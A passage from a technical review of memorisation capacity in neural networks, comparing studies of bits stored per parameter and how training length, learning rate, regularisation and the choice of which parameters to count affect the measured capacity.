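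A network trained only on correct labels still learns to tell individual items apart. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every ImageNet photograph an extra, random label. They trained a vision transformer on the correct labels and a single added layer on the random ones. The added layer predicted about 70% of the random labels, but it failed when they attached it to an untrained network. The random labels must be stored in the added layer, since the rest of the network was never trained on them. The result shows how well the trained network separates photographs, but not how much it has memorised about them.

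### More classes

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also varied the number of classes by randomly merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs. As the number of classes rose, convolutional networks fitted fewer images when the labels were correct and more when they were random. The first result is expected, because the network has to learn finer distinctions.

The second result is hard to explain by counting bits. A random label carries 1 bit when there are two classes and 6.6 bits when there are 100. If the number of bits a network could store set the limit, a network that fitted 6,600 images with two classes would fit only 1,000 with 100 classes. The networks fitted more images than this predicts, so something other than the number of bits they could store must have limited them when there were few classes.

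Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' explanation is that networks tend to give similar images the same label and different images different labels. With two random classes, half of the pairs of images share a label, so the network has to group many images that look nothing alike. With 100 classes, only 1% of pairs share a label. But more classes also force the network to separate more similar images. Among pairs from the same original class, the share with different random labels rises from 50% to 99%. The explanation works only if grouping unlike images is harder than separating similar ones, which the experiment doesn't show.

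The output layer may be a simpler explanation. A network usually has one output per class, so its last layer has 50 times as many weights with 100 classes as with two. Unless the researchers kept the number of outputs fixed, these extra weights could have raised capacity. Liu's single linear layer fits this explanation, because it memorised about four random items per input dimension with 40 classes, compared with Cover's figure of two items per dimension for two classes. Liu's inputs were random numbers, so similarity between images can't explain the difference. The comparison is rough, however, because Liu counted the items a layer retained when given more than it could hold, while Cover counted the items a perceptron can fit perfectly.

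Transformers show the opposite trend. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of possible answers:

| Possible answers | Bits in all facts | Parameters needed | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 61,000 | 34,000 | 1.8 |
| 3,072 | 107,000 | 50,000 | 2.1 |
| 9,216 | 121,000 | 56,000 | 2.2 |

For the transformers, more possible answers made the facts harder to memorise, roughly as the bit count predicts. However, the number of relations fell from 96 to 1 as the number of answers rose, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of answers. The two results are still compatible. The convolutional networks fitted fewer randomly labelled images than they had parameters, so with two classes they stored less than one bit per parameter and probably had room for more. The transformers stored about two bits per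 parameter and may have had little room left.

### Medical facts

Changalidis and Härmä tested memorisation on real facts from SNOMED, a large database of medical terms and the relations between them. They converted the data into triples of a concept, a property and a related concept, such as "pneumonia, site, lung" (an invented example), and trained a transformer to predict the third part from the first two. After 500 epochs, a one-layer network recalled 46,811 of 50,000 triples, or 94%. Trained on 100,000 triples, the same design recalled 86,776, or 87%.

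The network failed to learn more than 3,000 triples in the smaller set even though it could hold over 86,000, so it can't have run out of room. Changalidis and Härmä say the reason is unclear and suggest that training may have got stuck.

Their later experiments, which varied the size and design of the network, point to the data instead. The number of missed triples hardly depended on the network, but it grew almost exactly with the square of the size of the set:

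| Triples offered | Triples missed by one-layer networks | Misses expected if they grow with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 126 | 126 |
| 50,000 | 3,061 | 3,150 |
| 70,000 | 5,913 | 6,174 |
| 100,000 | 11,760 | 12,600 |

The number of pairs in a set also grows about fourfold when the number of triples doubles. The misses could therefore come from pairs of triples that share a concept and a property but have different answers, since no network could get both right. Three triples that clash form three pairs but cause only two misses, which may be why the largest sets have slightly fewer misses than quadratic growth would predict.

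Changalidis and Härmä write that they kept only one answer for each combination of concept and property, which should have prevented such clashes. Some could have remained if, for example, different concepts shared a name. This is only an inference from the totals, but searching the dataset for repeated combinations would confirm or refute it.

They also conclude that vector size matters more than depth. This is clearest for learning speed. Networks with larger vectors learned faster, while one- and two-layer networks with the same vector size learned at nearly the same rate. The final totals were almost identical. One-layer networks recalled 88,236 of 100,000 triples with vectors of 16 numbers and 88,248 with vectors of 128. Only two-layer networks with vectors of 8 numbers recalled noticeably fewer, at 85,935. Four-layer networks recalled no more than shallower ones, and somewhat fewer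 with most activation functions.

None of these networks was close to full. The smallest had 2.9 million parameters, and 100,000 triples can contain at most 200,000 different concepts, so each answer carries at most 17.6 bits. The largest set therefore held at most about 0.6 bits per parameter of the smallest network. The totals are a lower bound on capacity, and we can learn little from them about how capacity depends on vector size or depth.

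### Why paths were easier than triples

Changalidis and Härmä also generated paths that move through the database from one concept to the next. The network had to predict each concept from all the concepts and relations before it. It learned paths much faster than triples and made almost no mistakes. One-layer networks got every prediction right for 20,000 paths and 99.95% right for 50,000. The paper reports over 99.5% for 100,000 paths, although its table gives 99.4%.

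Changalidis and Härmä think the paths helped because they capture relationships and patterns in the data. A path stays within one part of the database, so the earlier concepts could narrow down the possible answers. If so, some of the correct predictions would reflect generalisation. A longer cue could also help by distinguishing two facts that share a concept and a relation, without making the answer more predictable.

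However, most predictions can't have had much context. The paths were supposed to contain four to six concepts, which would give three to five predictions each, but 100,000 paths produced only 167,965 predictions, or about 1.7 per path. If every path contributed at least one prediction, about 60% of the predictions were for the second concept in a path, where the cue is one concept and one relation, as in a triple.

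The way the researchers built the paths may explain this better. At each step, they checked that the path had not already used the same combination of concept and relation. If this check covered the whole dataset and not just the current path, it would have removed the clashes that may have caused the missed triples. It would also explain why predictions per path fell from 1.75 for 20,000 paths to 1.68 for 100,000, since fewer unused combinations would remain as the dataset grew. Training on the same paths with randomly reassigned concepts would show how much the context helps.

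### Low-value text in the training mix

Other text in the training data can also reduce how many facts a network stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed two sets of fictional biographies. One eighth of the training text described people the model was supposed to learn about, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The rest was junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million other people. The best models stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures without the junk, but only about a twentieth as much about the first set of people when the junk was included.

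More exposures recovered most of the loss, and so did a special token placed at the start of every useful biography. The table shows approximate bits of useful knowledge per parameter, calculated from the reported losses:

| Exposures to each useful fact | With junk | With junk, useful text marked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 600 | 0.67 | not reported |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | not reported |

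Even after 1,000 exposures, the models trained with unmarked junk data stored less than 1 bit per parameter, compared with 2 bits for models trained without it.

The junk must have made the useful facts harder to learn, rather than simply filling up the models. In typical runs, each person in the junk appeared less than once on average during training, and Allen-Zhu and Li consider what the models learned about these people negligible. The updates from junk text may have interfered with those from useful text.

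When the junk repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, the models stored as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without any junk. They could learn those few biographies early and then had little left to learn from them.

The special token probably works because it shows the model which text contains facts that will come up again. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a web address at the start of each page, and they expect that models could learn without labels which sites are rich in knowledge. Their test was an easy case, because the token marked all the useful text and none of the junk. Real websites mix the two, so the benefit is likely to be smaller.

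## How training changes measured capacity

A network may fail to memorise a dataset because it has reached its capacity or because training stopped too soon, and you can't tell which from a single result. Suppose an adapter has stored 600,000 bits of a 1.4-million-bit dataset when training ends. If the adapter is full, that figure is its capacity, but if it was still learning, it would have stored more in a longer run.

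### Exposures

An exposure is one presentation of an item during training. When Allen-Zhu and Li raised the number of exposures to each fact from 100 to 1,000, the capacity of their best models rose from about 1 bit per parameter to about 2.

Each time a model trains on a fact counts as an exposure, even if the wording changes. In the main experiments, a program rewrote each biography every time, choosing from 50 sentence templates for each detail, so the models rarely trained on the same text twice. In another experiment, each person had one fixed biography, which the models trained on 1,000 times. These models stored slightly less than with rewording, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that they wasted some capacity on the sentence structures.

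If an experimenter trains for T steps with B items per step, each of N items gets on average

$$\text{exposures} = \frac{BT}{N}$$

With a fixed number of training steps, each sequence gets fewer exposures as the dataset grows. This probably explains why Morris and colleagues' totals dropped with 4 million and 8 million sequences, where each sequence got only 512 and 256 exposures, respectively. To give each of 8 million sequences 1,000 exposures, they would have needed 3.9 million steps of 2,048 sequences instead of one million.

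Small datasets have the opposite problem, because they can reach 1,000 exposures in too few training steps. Allen-Zhu and Li write that language models typically need at least 50,000 steps, whatever the batch size. For 10,000 people, they therefore used batches of 24 stretches of text, which took about 140,000 steps. With the batches of 192 used for 100,000 people, the same number of exposures would have taken only 17,500 steps.

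### Memorisation slows down as the network fills up

The number of exposures a network needs also depends on how full it is. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* trained small transformers on random labels and recorded how many epochs they took to reach 99% accuracy. Here f is the load, measured as the bits in the dataset divided by the network's estimated capacity. Networks of many sizes, trained on datasets of ten sizes, fell roughly on a single curve:

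$$\text{epochs} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1f}$$

| Load, as a share of capacity | Epochs to reach 99% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 37 |
| 20% | 110 |
| 30% | 340 |
| 40% | 1,030 |
| 50% | 3,120 |

Filling each extra tenth of a network's capacity roughly triples the training time. Larger networks memorise a given dataset faster because it fills a smaller share of their capacity.

The measurements stop at a load of 51%, probably because training stopped at 5,000 epochs. A load of 54% would take 5,000 epochs according to the formula, and 1,076 of the 4,400 planned runs never reached 99% accuracy. A search for the largest set these networks fit would therefore have found only about half the capacity that the same study estimated by counting stored bits. If the curve continued to higher loads, even 50,000 epochs would raise the largest set only to about 75% of capacity. The real slowdown may be steeper,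 because the averages leave out failed runs.

The study also made memorisation look slower by measuring accuracy while dropout was active. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's signals during training. When scored with dropout off, the same networks reached 99% accuracy between two and fourteen times sooner. An experimenter who relies on the accuracy displayed during training could therefore reject a set that the network has already memorised.

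### Measuring at several training lengths

Since no single training length is obviously long enough, Tan and colleagues measured capacity at several. They couldn't take these measurements partway through one long run, because a high learning rate keeps disturbing what the network has stored. The network usually scores higher if the rate first falls to zero.

They solved this by copying the network during the run. After a short warm-up, the main run keeps its learning rate constant. For a budget of S steps, they copy the network at step 0.8S, lower the copy's learning rate steadily to zero over the remaining 0.2S steps, and score it. With a budget of 16,000 steps, for example, they make the copy at step 12,800 and train it for another 3,200. Each copy has had a complete training run, and the main run continues towards the next budget. Separate runs of 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 256,000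 steps would take 496,000 steps, while this method needs about 304,000.

The table shows bits per parameter for the 2.2-million-parameter language model and its adapters:

| What they trained | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps | Shortfall at 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 | 23% |
| Rank-16 adapter on attention and MLP | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 14% |
| Rank-5 adapter on MLP only | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 | 15% |
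| Rank-3 adapter on attention and MLP | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 | 19% |
| Rank-1 adapter on attention and MLP | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 | 29% |
| Rank-8 adapter on attention only | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 | 34% |

Doubling training from 16,000 to 32,000 steps raised measured capacity by 5–17%. The last doubling, from 128,000 to 256,000 steps, raised it by 6–7% for the rank-1 and attention-only adapters and by 2–4% for the others.

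The order of the measured capacities stayed the same throughout, but the gaps between them changed. The whole model stored 4% more per parameter than the rank-16 adapter after 16,000 steps, and 16% more after 256,000 steps. A short experiment would have suggested that the two store almost the same amount per parameter.

Slow growth in measured capacity doesn't prove that a network is nearly full. If the measurement kept rising by 6% with each doubling of training, five more doublings would raise it by about a third, but would require 32 times as much training.

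Adapters on pretrained models can appear to store almost nothing if training is too short. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on the smallest Pythia model to memorise 70 random sequences, which together contained about one bit of information per trainable parameter. The adapter had stored none of this information after 2,000 steps, 2% after 4,000, 35% after 8,000 and 73% after 16,000. Much of the early training went into undoing the model's bias towards ordinary text.

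### Batch size and learning rate

Härmä and colleagues found that transformers trained with small batches memorised few sequences. The number memorised rose with batch size and levelled off at a batch size of around 512, which the researchers then used for their main experiments.

Härmä and colleagues link the poor results with small batches to noise in the gradient. An update based on a few items may improve the network's answers on those items but worsen its answers on others. A larger batch averages out some of this noise, and a lower learning rate reduces the damage from each mistaken update. They used the Adam optimiser's default settings, which keep the learning rate constant, so smaller batches might have worked better with a falling rate.

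The biographies are weak evidence for this. Allen-Zhu and Li lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak during each run and reached about 2 bits per parameter, even with their smallest batches of about 70 biographies. Each biography states six facts, so those batches still covered more than 400 facts, not far below 512.

Larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch, which may have contributed to the false failures Attri and Guth saw when they scaled batch size and learning rate with the dataset.

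Tuning the learning rate matters most when training is short. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the learning rate hardly affected the result after 1,000 exposures, but they had to choose it carefully for 100. They tried two or three rates for most of the largest datasets. Measurements from short runs are therefore lower and harder to compare.

Training for longer doesn't correct a learning rate that is too high. At a rate of 0.003, an attention adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 7% of 1,200 sequences after 2,000 steps and 21% after 4,000, but nothing after 8,000 or 16,000. Tan and colleagues lowered the rate to zero before each measurement, so the extra steps at the high rate must have caused the loss. The same adapter design did store information at a rate of 0.001.

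### Optimisers

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared optimisers by how many images a network could fit perfectly (its EMC). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each update from a small batch, while full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set. With correctly labelled photographs, the convolutional networks fitted more images with SGD than with full-batch descent, and about as many as with Shampoo, a more elaborate optimiser that rescales the updates. Many researchers had expected the noise in SGD to make networks fit less.

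The advantage of SGD and Shampoo disappeared when the labels were random. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that these optimisers fit more images with correct labels because they find solutions that generalise better. Comparing optimisers on correctly labelled data can therefore be a misleading way to measure memorisation.

The optimiser can still affect memorisation. Friedland and Krell had to use L-BFGS to fit random labels with their tiny networks, because Adam and SGD mostly failed. Larger networks may have many more weight settings that fit the same labels, which would make it easier for any optimiser to find one. The convergence checks in the EMC procedure also exclude runs that stopped early, so a slower optimiser doesn't lower the measured capacity if it eventually fits the data. With a fixed number of steps, it could still give a lower capacity.

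### Weight decay, label smoothing and dropout

Regularisers are changes to training meant to improve performance on new data. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that two common ones, weight decay and label smoothing, reduced the number of images that convolutional networks could fit.

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. In the common optimiser AdamW, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If nothing in the data pushed back, a weight would halve every

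$$\frac{\ln 2}{\eta\lambda}$$

steps. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, η was 0.001 and λ was 1, so the weights would halve every 693 steps. On the largest dataset in its capacity test, with 9,300 labels, this is about 36 epochs. Training has to keep restoring what the decay removes.

Allen-Zhu and Li used much weaker weight decay and reduced it further for long runs. At the peak learning rate, decay alone would halve the weights every 35,000 steps in their runs on data about 10,000 people. With 10 million people, halving would take 2.3 million steps, more than twice the length of the run. Tan and colleagues used no weight decay in their capacity tests.

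Strong weight decay is probably one reason the networks in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter, a fifth of what Tan and colleagues measured for their fully trained model. But the two studies also differ in task, dropout and stopping rule, so the effect of weight decay alone is unknown. The lower figure helps predict how those networks behave under the same training, but they could probably store much more without regularisation.

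Label smoothing trains a network to give the correct answer a probability slightly below 1. With ten classes and 10% smoothing, the target is 0.91. A network that matched this target exactly would still need 0.14 bits to encode each label, so a count of stored bits would be 4% too low even if every answer were right. That undercount can't explain the lower EMC, which depends only on whether the answers are correct. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues point out that smoothing changes the loss itself, so the network may not end up at a minimum of the ordinary loss.

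Sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly, did not reduce capacity, even with random labels. It improved performance on new data in the same experiments, so generalisation can improve without reducing memorisation.

### Tuning effort

Collins and colleagues did the most extensive tuning. For each combination of task, design, depth and size, their automatic tuner typically completed several hundred to several thousand full training runs, some millions of steps long. The whole study took thousands of years of processor time.

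After this much tuning, the designs differed very little in capacity. Collins and colleagues therefore conclude that many earlier comparisons of recurrent networks mainly reflected how well researchers had trained each design.

Few experimenters have the resources to tune training settings thoroughly. Härmä and colleagues, for example, relied on default settings and five restarts. Restarts protect against an unlucky start, but they can't correct a setting that is wrong in every run. Uneven tuning can especially distort comparisons between networks. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* found that tuning too few settings changed how capacity appeared to grow with width.

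With a limited budget, it makes sense to tune on a dataset close in size to the network's expected capacity. A network far below capacity learns quickly with many settings, so tuning on a small dataset does little to identify the ones that work near capacity.

### Telling a full network from an undertrained one

| Test | If training is the limit | If storage is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train several times longer | Stored bits rise substantially | Stored bits rise by a few percent at most |
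| Offer far fewer items | The network still fails to fit them | The network fits them all |
| Offer more items for the same number of steps | Total stored bits may fall | Total stored bits stay level |
| Change the learning rate or batch size | The result changes a lot | The best settings give similar results |
| Repeat with new random seeds | Some runs succeed and others fail badly | Runs store similar totals |
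| Check when successful runs finish | Many finish close to the time limit | Most finish well before it |
| Freeze part of the network | Stored bits may rise | Stored bits stay level or fall |

If a network stores less in total as the dataset grows, that is strong evidence of a training problem. A network that can store 70 sequences could, in principle, store the same 70 from a larger set and treat the rest as unknown. Yet the adapter that Tan and colleagues trained for the smallest Pythia model stored about 36,000 bits from 70 sequences, 29,000 from 140 and none from 280. This isn't quite proof, because a network may need some capacity to avoid confident mistakes on the sequences it has not stored.

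In principle, a fully trainable network can do almost anything that the same network can do with some layers frozen. If freezing layers raises measured capacity, as it seemed to for Härmä and colleagues, the fully trainable network probably needed more training.

Researchers can use finishing times to spot capacity measurements that may be too low, without any extra runs. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, single-layer networks typically reached their result about halfway through the allowed time, while deeper ones took between 77% and 91% of it. The deeper networks had less time left to improve, so their measured capacities are more likely to be too low.

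To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can start with a dataset slightly too large for the network and make three further measurements:

1. Train a new network on the same data for four times as long, with the learning rate falling to zero at the end.
2. Double the number of items and the number of steps, so that each item gets as many exposures as before.
3. Repeat the original run with a learning rate about a third as high.

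If none of these raises the total by more than a few percent, the network is probably close to the most it can store with that kind of training. The lower learning rate is essential. The attention adapter that lost everything at a rate of 0.003 would still measure zero after longer training at that rate, so it could be mistaken for a network with no capacity.

The rank-5 MLP adapter nearly passes. After 256,000 steps, it had stored 109,000 bits from 436 sequences, 118,000 from 872 and 121,000 from 1,744. The last doubling of the dataset added only 3%, while halving the exposures per sequence, and the last doubling of the training time added 2–4%. Tan and colleagues don't report results at a lower learning rate for this adapter, but its capacity is probably not far above 121,000 bits, or 3.15 bits per parameter.

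## Comparing published figures: is capacity proportional to parameters?

Published estimates of memorisation capacity range from about 0.8 to 5 bits per parameter. Researchers used different data, scoring methods and training times, and counted different parameters, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean that a network can memorise more per parameter.

| Study and network | Bits per parameter | Item | Success measure | Parameters counted | Training length |
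|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues, recurrent networks | about 5 | Coin-toss label, 1 bit | Accuracy converted into bits | All | Up to millions of steps, with over 1,000 tuning runs per size |
| Morris and colleagues, GPT-style transformers | 3.6 | 64 random tokens, 704 bits | Codelength | All | 1 million steps of 2,048 sequences |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, GPT-2 models | 2 | Fictional biography, 48 bits plus the name | Codelength of the facts only | All except those for unused tokens | 1,000 exposures |
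| *Local Redundancy*, time-series transformer | 1.7 | 672 random numbers | Squared error converted into bits | All | 1,000 epochs (2,000 steps) |
| *Local Redundancy*, image classifier | 1.0 | Random label from 1,000 classes, 10 bits | Codelength | All | 1,000 epochs (800,000 steps) |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, small transformers | 0.8 | Random label from 115 tokens, 6.8 bits | Codelength, with no floor at zero | All | Up to 5,000 epochs |

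### What the differences can explain

Expressing capacity in bits removes most of the effect of item type. A network with a million parameters would hold about 5 million coin-toss labels at the first rate and 5,100 token sequences at the second, a ratio of nearly 1,000, but the ratio in bits is 1.4. Some effect remains because networks also have to learn things that the bit count doesn't include, such as English sentence patterns or how to tell 819,200 pictures apart.

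A likely reason the recurrent networks come first is that they used every weight five times on each input. Collins and colleagues found that capacity per parameter rose with the number of time steps, although each extra step added less. The success measure can't explain the networks' lead, because converting accuracy into bits gives only a minimum. For the figure at the bottom of the table, not setting negative values to zero can only lower the total, but nobody has measured by how much.

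Training length probably explains part of the gap between 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter. The 6.86-million-parameter network of Morris and colleagues could store about 35,650 sequences. A million training steps on that many sequences would include each one about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography.

The two figures from *Local Redundancy* come from one network and one dataset size each, so neither is a maximum over several sizes. The tests were meant to check that the paper's artificial data gave a stable measure of plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning. The image labels contained only about 1.5 bits per parameter, so the classifier could not have stored more than that. It stored two thirds of this information, which could mean that it had reached its capacity or that it needed more training.

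The time-series transformer had no such ceiling, because its targets were Gaussian random numbers, which a network can always reproduce more precisely. It received 2,048 stretches of random noise and had to output 96 further time steps of seven variables for each, or 1.4 million numbers in total. With 2.26 million parameters, 1.7 bits per parameter comes to about 2.8 bits per number, which corresponds to a squared error of 2% of the variance. The run had only 2,000 steps, at two per epoch, so a longer one might have given a higher figure.

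### Which parameters to count

A language model has an embedding table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Researchers can include the whole table in the parameter count, only the rows for tokens that occur in the data, or none of it. This choice hardly matters for a large network with a small vocabulary, but it can greatly change the result for a small network.

Morris and colleagues count the embedding table once, since their networks use the same rows for input and output. At 32-bit precision, leaving out the table would raise the figure for their smallest network from 4.23 bits per parameter to about 23, because the table holds most of that network's parameters. For their network with 6.86 million parameters, the figure would rise only from 3.96 to 4.3.

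Allen-Zhu and Li leave the embedding rows for unused tokens out of their parameter count. Their biographies use only 3,275 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so they count the small version of GPT-2 as having 88 million parameters instead of the usual 124 million. For this model, 2 bits per parameter by their count is equivalent to 1.4 by the usual one. Their choice is reasonable because an unused row holds no facts, but applying the 2-bit figure to a model's advertised size will probably overestimate its capacity somewhat.

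### The case for proportionality

Despite these differences, in most studies doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the number of stored bits. Collins and colleagues found this over several orders of magnitude in recurrent networks, and Allen-Zhu and Li found it from 1 million to 500 million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* also reports an almost perfect linear fit, but only for networks with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters.

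Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with real facts. Most of the facts came from a commercial table of 10 million companies with 22 fields, such as founding date and legal representative. They trained networks with Qwen's architecture to give the value when prompted with a company and a field, and defined capacity as the largest number of facts a network could learn with at least 95% accuracy. For a fixed number of epochs, capacity rose linearly with the number of parameters outside the embedding table. A line fitted to networks with up to 38 million such parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million.

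The slope depended on training time. Capacity followed the curve

$$C = C^* - a\,e^{-bE}$$

where E is the number of epochs, C\* is the level that capacity approaches with unlimited training, and a and b are fitted constants. With fewer than about 35 epochs, the network could memorise almost nothing accurately, and capacity levelled off only at about 1,000. As a check, Lu and colleagues trained a network on 10% more facts than C\*, and it still failed after 3,000 epochs.

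They also tested facts from Wikidata, a public database, and again found a straight line. They extended the line to estimate that memorising all 15 billion Wikidata facts in 100 epochs would take a model with 1,000 billion parameters outside the embedding table. This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 0.5 billion parameters in total.

The estimate also allows 67 parameters per fact, which could hold 133 bits at 2 bits per parameter. Picking one answer from 100 million equally likely ones takes only 27 bits. Some Wikidata values, such as long identification codes, contain more, but the estimate probably reflects what such a model learns in 100 epochs more than the most it could hold.

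### A logarithmic law for width

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* seems to contradict all of this. It reports that the width a transformer needs (the length of each token's vector) grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The number of parameters outside the embedding table grows with the square of the width, so it also grows far more slowly than the number of facts.

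The researchers used a small GPT-2-style transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each entity and relation had its own token, and the network had to predict a fact's object from its subject and relation. The 11 main datasets ranged from 45 to 49,920 random facts. For each dataset, the researchers looked for the narrowest network that could learn every fact. They started at width 32, halved the width until training failed, and then located the minimum more precisely.

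Every update used the whole dataset, and each run had up to 40,000 updates after a short warm-up, so a fact could get 40,000 exposures. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, the weight decay and how quickly the learning rate fell. It completed 60 trials for each of two learning-rate schedules, with three random seeds per trial. For N facts, the best fit for the required width d was

$$d = 2.756\,\ln(N+80.6) - 10.09$$

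Under this formula, doubling the number of facts adds about 1.9 to the width at large N. The researchers checked each candidate formula by comparing its distance from the average measured width with the spread among the three seeds. The logarithm with an offset passed (p = 0.67, with failure below 0.05). A plain logarithm, a straight line and a power law with or without an offset all failed.

The case against a power law depends on the largest datasets. Both a logarithm and a power law passed with data up to 6,240 facts, and the power law failed once the researchers included 12,480. They repeated the experiment with OLMo-3, a more recent transformer design, but only up to 6,240 facts, and again both passed. Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of the spread, particularly because widths are whole numbers and separate runs can easily give the same width.

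### Where the bits are

The largest dataset shows how this result fits with the others. Its 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, and the network needed a width of 19 to store them. Outside the embedding table, it had 12 × 19² + 15 × 19 = 4,617 parameters. The table had a row of 19 numbers for each of 16,640 entities and three relations, or about 316,000 parameters. The network therefore stored 152 bits per parameter excluding the table, or 2.2 including it.

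| Facts | Width | Parameters outside the table | Parameters in the table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 183 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 2,680 | 29,900 | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 4,617 | 316,000 | 152 | 2.18 |

A parameter stored in 16 or 32 bits can't hold 152 bits, so most of the information must be in the table. The overall figure levels off at about 2.2 bits per parameter, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found. Total storage is therefore roughly proportional to the total number of parameters in both studies, at least for the larger datasets.

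In fact, proportional storage by itself predicts a logarithmic law for width in this experiment. Each of the n entities is the subject of three facts, which contain 3 log₂ n bits, and it adds one row of d numbers to the table. If the network stores c bits per parameter and nearly all its parameters are in the table, then

$$c\,n\,d \approx 3n\log_2 n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \approx \frac{3}{c}\log_2 n$$

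With c = 2.2 and 16,640 entities, this gives a width of 19.1. If the parameters outside the table are included in the calculation, a constant 2.2 bits per parameter predicts the width about as well as the fitted logarithm does:

| Facts | Measured width | Fitted logarithm | Constant 2.2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| 3,120 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
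| 12,480 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 24,960 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 19.7 | 18.8 |

The value of 2.2 bits per parameter comes from the largest datasets, so the close match there is expected. For very small datasets, the constant rate predicts networks that are too narrow, because the networks trained on them stored fewer bits per parameter.

The researchers also describe their law as exponential growth of capacity with width. By their formula, a network of width 40 could memorise about 78 million facts with fewer than 20,000 parameters outside the table. But the table would need a row for each of 26 million entities, which comes to about a billion parameters.

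### Adding layers

The same study kept the width at 8 and looked for the largest number of facts that networks of different depths could memorise. Sixteen layers held 6.6 times as many facts as one layer. A straight line did not fit the results, while a logarithm and a power law with an exponent of 0.65 both did. This looks like a poor return on extra layers, but the totals show otherwise:

| Layers | Facts | Parameters, including the table | Bits in all facts | Bits per parameter |
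|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 2,900 | 5,800 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,580 | 6,000 | 14,300 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 10,400 | 24,900 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3,290 | 15,800 | 33,200 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4,850 | 26,900 | 51,700 | 1.9 |

From one layer to 16, the number of parameters rose 9.4-fold and the number of bits stored rose 8.9-fold. The number of facts rose less than the number of bits because each fact had more possible answers in the larger sets. Storage per parameter declined beyond four layers, but training may be the cause. The deeper networks used most of their allotted time and were more likely to reach 100% accuracy and then lose it.

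### Light tuning and redundant facts

The researchers suggest that earlier studies found a linear law because those studies tuned and trained their networks too little. To test this, the researchers repeated the width experiment but tuned only the learning rate and batch size. The required width then grew roughly as N^0.75, so the number of parameters outside the table grew roughly as N^1.5. At that rate, doubling the number of facts nearly triples the number of these parameters needed.

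Light tuning can greatly change the apparent law, but in this test it produced a steeper law than the linear one in earlier studies. The way researchers count parameters better explains the disagreement. Lu and colleagues also leave the embedding table out of their count, but their vocabulary stays the same as they add facts, so the table can't grow with the dataset.

Tuning also affected whether redundancy among the facts reduced the width a network needed. In one type of dataset, every relation was symmetric, so half of the facts followed from the other half. In another, one relation combined the other two, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent", so a third of the facts followed from the rest. With full tuning, both types needed narrower networks than random facts did at every dataset size from 360 facts upwards. With light tuning, they needed the same width as random facts.

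This may explain why Lu and colleagues found almost no savings from redundancy. Their networks remembered no more when they learned to give both a company's registration number from its name and its name from the number than when the two directions covered different companies. Learning companies' longitudes didn't help the networks learn the differences between those longitudes either. Only closely related fields of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, were easier to learn together.

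But the tasks also differ. A symmetric relation uses the same relation and the same single-token names in both directions, whereas a registration number and a company name are different kinds of text. Subtracting longitudes also requires arithmetic. Nobody has run the company experiments with the fuller tuning, so it is unclear how much of the difference that tuning would remove.

### If the embedding table could not grow

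*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* does not test whether the logarithmic law would hold with a table of fixed size, as its researchers acknowledge. Their experiment with 9,216 facts and a varying number of possible answers suggests that it would not. When they switched from 9,216 entities and one relation to 96 of each, the table shrank from about 55,000 parameters to 8,600. The rest of the network had to grow from 522 parameters to about 25,000 to memorise the same number of facts, even though the facts contained only half as many bits.

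A direct test would use a fixed vocabulary and spell each entity's name with several tokens, so researchers could add entities without adding rows. If storage stayed at about 2 bits per parameter, the rest of the network would have to grow in proportion to the number of bits stored. At a fixed depth, its width would then grow roughly with the square root of that number.

Results from Morris and colleagues, who always used a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, fit this prediction. Doubling the width of their eight-layer networks from 128 to 256 raised capacity 3.7-fold, close to the fourfold increase that the square-root rule implies. However, their networks memorised random sequences and were tuned much less, so the prediction still needs to be tested on facts with well-tuned networks.

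### Theorems with a square root

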